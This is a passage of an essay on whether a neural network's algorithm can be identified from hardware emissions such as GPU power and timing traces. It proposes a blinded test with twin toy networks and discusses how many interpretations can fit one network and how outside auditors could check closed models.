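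A decoder that can read a, b and c from an emissions trace can add a and b itself and output the sum, even if the network stores b + c instead. Accurate decoding of a + b therefore wouldn't show that the network calculated it.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) benchmarked language-model agents on writing explanations of 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. The agents could run experiments inside the networks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent scored 0.83 out of 1 for describing the overall task but only 0.59 for describing what each component did. It could have worked out much of the task without understanding the circuit, because it also saw examples of inputs and outputs. The best agent chose the right category for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common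 of the five categories.

### Why networks of the same shape are hard to tell apart

Someone who has only emissions knows far less than these agents. A dense network uses all its weights for every input, so it normally runs the same operations each time. Two dense networks of the same shape also run the same operations in the same order on matrices of the same size, even if their algorithms differ. A decoder that lists layers would give identical lists for a majority network that stores a + b and one that stores b + c, and nobody could tell the two apart from a correct profiler log either.

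Any difference in their emissions has to come from the numbers being multiplied, which do affect a GPU's power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an experiment on an NVIDIA A100 in which multiplying large matrices of random values took 67% more power than multiplying fixed-value matrices of the same size. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that random inputs use more power because more bits flip. The A100 has 3,456 units for this type of multiplication, and each takes in 192 bits that can flip between cycles.

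The random multiplication was also about 4% slower, but a difference in values doesn't always affect timing. *Supercharging Olmo-core* describes another experiment in which different values changed the power by almost 40%, while the average running time stayed the same to the microsecond. An observer who can measure only time might therefore be unable to tell which of two same-shape networks is running.

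Random and fixed matrices are extreme cases, and the emissions of two trained networks would probably differ much less. Still, Horvath and colleagues recovered individual weights from small GPUs, so emissions can carry quite specific information. Connecting those emissions with an algorithm is harder. Reordering a network's neurons changes the sequence of numbers on the chip but not the algorithm, so two networks that both store a + b could have less similar emissions than two networks with different algorithms. A decoder trained on one network for each algorithm might only learn to recognise those two sets of weights.

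### A proposed test

In a proposed test, researchers would train 30 majority networks of the same shape to store a + b, each from different random starting weights. They would then copy each network and switch the copy's input connections from a and c. The copy would store b + c but have the same outputs and the same set of weights as the original. Before recording any emissions, the researchers would confirm both algorithms by swapping values inside the networks.

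Because of the twins, a decoder can't succeed just by learning that one algorithm tends to have larger weights or more zeros. It has to use the way the trace changes with the input. Consider the three inputs that contain a single 1, all of which give the output 0:

| Inputs compared | If the network stores a + b | If the network stores b + c |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) | Later layers do the same work | Later layers do different work |
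| (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) | Later layers do different work | Later layers do the same work |

For example, a network that stores a + b stores 1 for both inputs in the first row, and c is 0 for both. If its later layers receive only those two numbers, they perform the same computation for both inputs, and their emissions should match except for noise.

The researchers would record every network on one chip at a fixed clock speed, in random order and with no other jobs running. They would use 20 of the pairs to develop the decoder. From each of the other ten pairs, they would choose one network by a coin toss and give its traces and inputs to people who don't know its algorithm. These people would write an explanation of each network that predicts the results of particular swaps, so that it could be scored on its predictions rather than on how convincing it sounds. Someone guessing between the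 two algorithms in each pair would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

The test also needs cases in which neither answer is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. If the emissions method reports that a random network stores a + b, its other explanations are doubtful too. The researchers could also secretly include networks that store a + c. A decoder that only chooses between two labels would get these wrong, but a method that works out the algorithm might not.

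The method should do no better than chance when given mismatched traces. The researchers should then repeat the test on another copy of the chip. If the method fails there, its successes on the original chip may still be genuine, but they would support a claim only about that chip.

A three-bit network does so little arithmetic that a GPU's other activity might hide the emissions from it, so a microcontroller would be easier to start with. A failure on either device would be hard to interpret unless the researchers had first shown that the signal depends on the stored value.

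### Several explanations for one network

Larger tests could use algorithms that networks learn on their own. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways trained networks do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Both represent numbers as points on a circle. The "Clock" algorithm multiplies values derived from the inputs, while the "Pizza" algorithm averages the two inputs' points and then needs only absolute values.

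These may not count as different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite their low-level differences. An explanation at that level might be correct for both networks without distinguishing them, so researchers would have to choose the level of detail before scoring explanations.

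Several explanations can fit the same network even at a fixed level of detail. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. They also searched for places in the network where either of two candidate algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

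These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so they overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know the algorithm. But the two candidate algorithms were different, and both passed. The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, so toy networks with one task may be an unusually bad case, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models.

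For the majority network, the result of a swap therefore depends on where in the network the experimenter makes it. A network might keep a + b in one place and b + c in another. An explanation drawn from emissions would probably narrow a value's location to a layer at best, so the scorer would have to search that layer for the value. Trying more places makes a wrong explanation more likely to pass. One remedy is to use some swaps to find the place and others to score the explanation, with the same search for every rival explanation.

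A built network can also have valid descriptions other than its design. For bits a and b, the sum a + b is 0, 1 or 2, and the pair "a AND b" and "a OR b" contains the same information. An explanation that uses the pair isn't wrong just because the designers wrote a sum. Comparisons between circuits can also depend on small choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that two models appeared to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but far fewer when ties were broken at random.

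### Checks on a closed model

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's weights or swap its internal values, but they can still test whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs on new inputs. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation needs only to make good predictions or help people control the model, even if other explanations do so equally well. That may be enough for someone who wants to know when the model will fail, but the two majority hypotheses show that it isn't enough to establish which algorithm the model runs. Good predictions are still necessary, because an explanation that predicts the wrong outputs doesn't describe what the model does on those inputs.

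Some predictions are also too easy. If a model answers 96% of 1,000 addition problems correctly, anyone who can add will predict 960 of its answers without knowing how it works. The other 40 are more useful, because a good explanation should let someone predict which problems the model gets wrong and what it answers instead. MIB can't test this for stored variables because it leaves out examples that the model gets wrong. As a control, someone should make the same predictions without the traces.

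An observer who can choose the inputs and record the emissions could predict the traces as well as the outputs. The inputs (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) all produce the same output, so comparing their traces tests something that output predictions can't, and it requires no access to the network's internal values. An explanation of a larger model would similarly have to specify which inputs lead to the same intermediate result.

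Such a check could still reject a correct explanation, because real networks often carry information they don't use for the task, and this might make the later traces differ. It could also accept a wrong explanation if noise hid a real difference. The developer could provide stronger evidence by running the swaps for the auditor and returning only the outputs. This would keep the weights secret, but the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the swaps correctly.
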